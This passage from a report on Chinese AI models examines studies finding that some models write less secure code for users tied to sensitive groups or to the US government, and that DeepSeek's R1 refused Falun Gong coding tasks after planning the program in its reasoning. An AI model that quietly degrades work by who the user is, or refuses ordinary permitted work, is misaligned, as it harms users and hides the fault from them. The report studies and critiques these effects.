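The Tibet figure is weaker evidence than it looks. Each combination produced 250 answers. If the 19 percent also rests on 250 answers, chance would produce a gap this large in about 3 percent of comparisons, or three or four of the 120, counting gaps in both directions. The set of significant results is more persuasive, because it includes Tibet, Uyghurs and Falun Gong, all sensitive subjects in China. Lawfare also points out that the evidence leaves readers to assume that other models did better on code for industrial control systems.

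R1's refusals are easier to interpret. It refused to write code for Falun Gong in 45 percent of cases, while Western models almost always complied. Sometimes it planned the whole program in its reasoning and then answered only that it could not help.

In 2026 Booz Allen Hamilton, a consulting firm that works for the American government, reported a similar effect in three of four Chinese models, especially when the user seemed to work for that government. OECD's *Chinese AI Models Generate Vulnerable Code for US Users, Raising Security Concerns* (2026), a partly AI-generated incident summary, lists all four as affected. Booz Allen made 3,389 test runs but could score only 1,016 because the models refused so often. That is an average of seven to eight scored runs for each combination of the five models and 27 political phrases tested. If a phrase also changed which tasks a model refused, the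 scored runs would not be a fair comparison.

Hirundo's test is narrower but measures security more directly. The company had Qwen3-Coder write the same web service hundreds of times, changing only the customer's name, and then attacked the finished programs. At least one attack succeeded against 70 percent of the 190 programs written for an American defence contractor and 59 percent of the 190 written for a Chinese one. Programs for a Hong Kong democracy group were 28 percent more likely to expose users' private data than programs for a neutral customer.

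Hirundo tested one model on one task, which it chose because that task had shown the clearest gap in a small trial of 11. Luria writes that the company proved the weakness lies in the weights and removed it by retraining the model. The retrained model no longer had any of the three main gaps, but the anoni.net community's *Measurements of censorship and code security gaps in China's open-weight Qwen models* (2026) reports that in another comparison it still wrote significantly less secure programs for the American contractor than for a neutral customer. Something about defence contractors in general may therefore explain part of the difference.

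All three companies have a commercial interest in the results. CrowdStrike sells security products, Booz Allen sells services to the government it describes as the main victim, and Hirundo sells repairs to models. Their results agree in direction, but they used different models, tasks and definitions of insecure code, so none replicates another. Anoni.net had found no independent replication of Hirundo's results by 1 November 2026. A university could run all the prompts on Chinese, American and European models, including prompts for customers the US government dislikes.

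Even if the effect is real, it could be unintentional. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write bad code. It suggests that political training taught the model to associate words like "Uyghurs" with something negative, and that this affected unrelated work. Hirundo says it cannot tell from its study whether anyone created the gap on purpose.

### Retrained versions

Several companies have retrained Chinese models to remove the restrictions, and they report large improvements:

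| Retrained model | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretic AI's Qwen3.8-27B | 113 sensitive questions in Chinese | 86.7% censored | 3.5% censored |
| Hirundo's Qwen3.6-35B | Hirundo's own 500 questions | 89.8% censored or in line with the party | 2.8% |
| Hirundo's Qwen3-Coder | The same 500 questions | 46.6% censored, biased or propaganda | 4.0% |
| Nous Research's Arete-27B, from Qwen3.8-27B | 803 open questions | 22% contained propaganda | 0.9% |

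Interpretic and Nous started from the same model, but Interpretic found a problem in 87 percent of the model's answers and Nous in 22 percent. Interpretic asked in Chinese, used questions that Pan and Xu had chosen for their sensitivity, and counted every kind of censorship. Nous took its questions from English-language sources, covered milder subjects such as education and the environment, and counted only answers that adopted the Chinese state's account. A "before" figure therefore doesn't show how often a typical user would have a problem.

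A model that stops refusing can still repeat the official line. After DeepSeek became famous in early 2025, developers released versions with the refusals removed, but the China Media Project found that these still gave slanted answers. *Guided Intelligence* reports that no retraining attempt it examined had removed all of the guidance. The best-known attempt is R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek's R1 from the American search company Perplexity. It refused questions about Tiananmen again after engineers compressed its weights.

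Nous Research's *Introducing Arete-27B* (2026) has the most informative numbers, because it scores facts and propaganda separately. For each question, the company listed two to four facts that a good answer should state. A model judge checked for them and had to quote a phrase before marking an answer as propaganda. These are some of the results:

| Model | Facts (0–5) | Answers with propaganda |
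|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 2.32 | 22% |
| Arete-27B | 2.98 | 0.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 3.10 | 15% |
| Google's Gemma 4 31B | 2.58 | 0.5% |
| Mistral Large 4 | 3.65 | 0.3% |

Retraining removed nearly all of the propaganda, but the score for facts rose by only 0.66 points. Much of that rise may come from the scoring rule, which gives zero to any answer that contradicts a listed fact. If the 21 percent of answers that no longer contained propaganda had all gone from 0 to 3 points, that alone would have raised the average by 0.63. GLM gave slightly more of the facts than Arete did but repeated official positions far more often, so a user who wants to know what happened in 1989 needs both scores.

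Nous Research describes Arete as retrained to "reinforce Western values", a different aim from accuracy. It has published its questions, required facts and grading instructions, so others can check whether the model is now slanted in another direction. Interpretic has not published its method and cautions that a substantive answer is not necessarily correct.

### Do users ask, and do builders notice?

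Nobody has published figures on how often users ask these products political questions, though people who want governments to act assume that they do. Some certainly do, since Waight and colleagues collected real questions about Xi Jinping. But someone who contacts Airbnb about a refund or uses Cursor to fix a program is unlikely to ask about Tiananmen. The risk is much higher with general chatbots such as NurAI and with tools for research or schoolwork. The CEIAS results show that the problem extends beyond questions about China, since a student who asks about press freedom in the United States may also get Beijing's views.

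The next assumption is that builders do not notice a model's political errors. Companies normally test a model on the work they need it to do, and a model can write excellent code while giving false answers about Xinjiang. Finding such errors takes time and some knowledge of Chinese politics. They can also be hard to trigger, as NurAI's misplaced apostrophe shows.

A newer case suggests that even large companies can miss restrictions inherited from a Chinese model. Many AI services use a small "decision model" to judge whether a request is acceptable before the main model answers. *Perplexity and Cloudflare Decision Models Carry China Bias* (Leybovich, 2026) reports that Perplexity's Qwen-based decision model rated requests about China as more worthy of restriction than matching requests about other places, by 16 points out of 100. The gap was 15.8 points for Cloudflare's model and practically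 zero for OpenAI's. An American chatbot could therefore block a question about China because of a Qwen model that its users never see.

Hirundo published these results too, along with repaired versions of 17 decision models, so the results also need an independent check. Google's decision model had a gap of 5.1 points, which suggests that being derived from a Chinese model is not the only cause.

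At least two builders, Perplexity and Nous, noticed the restrictions and retrained their models because of them. In the first half of 2025, 87 percent of 292 European AI users told the research firm Artificial Analysis that they would be willing to use Chinese models. These users may not have known about the restrictions, or may have thought they didn't matter for their work.

### The case that the concern is overstated

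Chinese models differ greatly, so a blanket warning about them will often be wrong. Ozerov disputes the common belief that their pro-government positions are "highly impenetrable", and found some whose answers openly criticise Beijing. Qwen2.5, which thousands of developers have built on, can discuss the Tiananmen massacre in several languages. In the CEIAS test, roughly 90 percent of the English answers about countries other than Taiwan had no serious problem.

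American models have related faults. They describe China more favourably when answering in Chinese, and several refuse to criticise certain foreign leaders. Users usually can't retrain them, because most of the leading ones are closed. Nous Research argues that the big AI companies have very similar worldviews and that open-weight models protect against this, as long as someone can alter them.

There is also no good evidence yet that slanted answers from these products change what people believe. *Guided Intelligence* acknowledges that it is hard to tell how users react when facts and propaganda appear side by side. Some may accept both and others reject both as lies.

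These points are a good argument against treating every Chinese model as a propaganda tool. They are less convincing for a general chatbot or a school product. An error rate of 10 percent would be unacceptable in a textbook, and the errors are concentrated in subjects for which a reader may have no other source.

### Disclosure and testing

*Guided Intelligence* calls on the European Union to make companies name the model underlying their product. It argues that the EU's AI Act mainly ensures that people know they are dealing with AI, not which AI it is. Many Chinese models also have licences that let developers use them without mentioning their origin.

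The report describes how a model's origin in DeepSeek could be hidden. A developer outside the EU builds a model on DeepSeek and renames it, and a European company then downloads that model and offers it to the public unchanged. The Act puts heavier duties on "providers", who develop AI systems, than on "deployers", who only use them. A deployer that substantially retrains or renames a system can become a provider, so the law may discourage companies from the retraining that could remove the Chinese restrictions. The stricter duties for high-risk uses do not apply yet, because an amendment postponed them to December 2027 and August 2028, according to the National Law Review.

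China already requires apps to name the model they use.

Naming the base model would take very little effort and would help journalists and researchers decide which products to examine. An ordinary user would learn much less from it. "Based on Qwen" could mean Qwen2.5, which discusses Tiananmen, or Qwen3, which refuses questions that Qwen2.5 answered. It could also mean Arete, which no longer gives most of its former official-line answers.

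Testing the finished product would give better information. CEIAS needed only 1,480 questions per language, and a company could put a few hundred to its own chatbot in each language it supports. Deciding who writes the questions and what counts as a good answer is difficult, especially if the law requires the test. A government that sets the correct answers about history for every chatbot would be copying part of the Chinese system. Requiring companies to test their chatbots and publish the results, without setting a pass mark, would avoid most of this problem.

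### Bans, prices and export controls

Governments have restricted DeepSeek mostly because of data security. Italy's data protection authority ordered a block on the company's chatbot in January 2025 over its handling of personal data. Australia and Taiwan barred government bodies from using DeepSeek the following month on security grounds. The United States has restricted federal use of Chinese models, particularly DeepSeek, as Nous Research notes. House committees are also investigating Airbnb, Cursor and DoorDash over their use of Chinese models, according to Luria.

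A ban on the DeepSeek app keeps users' data from going to the company's servers, but it doesn't affect a model that a local company has downloaded and renamed. Although the data can then stay in the country, the answers still come from the same weights. A ban on all Chinese models and their derivatives would cover these products, but it would be hard to enforce without a disclosure rule and would also cover retrained versions such as Arete.

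Opponents of bans point to the models' low cost. A Nigerian start-up founder who builds on DeepSeek told Bloomberg that such models are "flexible, low-cost" and help keep data in the country. In 2025 the price advantage was doubtful, at least for companies that pay per use, because NIST found that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. By 2026 DeepSeek V4 Pro was usually cheaper in CAISI's tests. Developers who want to run a model themselves can choose Google's Gemma, but Nous Research picked Qwen3.8-27B, partly because it considered that model the best for local use.

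Access can matter for security too. In *How a Chinese model stopped a cyberattack when US guard rails failed*, an opinion article about an attack on Hugging Face, Wei (2026) argues that closed models are not inherently safer and that countries should cooperate to manage the risks.

Beijing could also restrict the supply of Chinese models abroad. On 16 October 2026 China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. As AsiaOne reported in *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers the deployment of restricted models overseas but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology already public through open-source releases or papers and would simplify licensing for open-source exports. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable.

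The draft would therefore not affect the Qwen, DeepSeek and Kimi models that foreign companies have already downloaded, or the restrictions built into them. It is less certain whether future models will be available to download. If Beijing kept the weights of the best new models in China but still allowed access through apps and programming interfaces, foreign users would depend more on services that Chinese companies run and can filter, and outside developers would have no weights to test or retrain.
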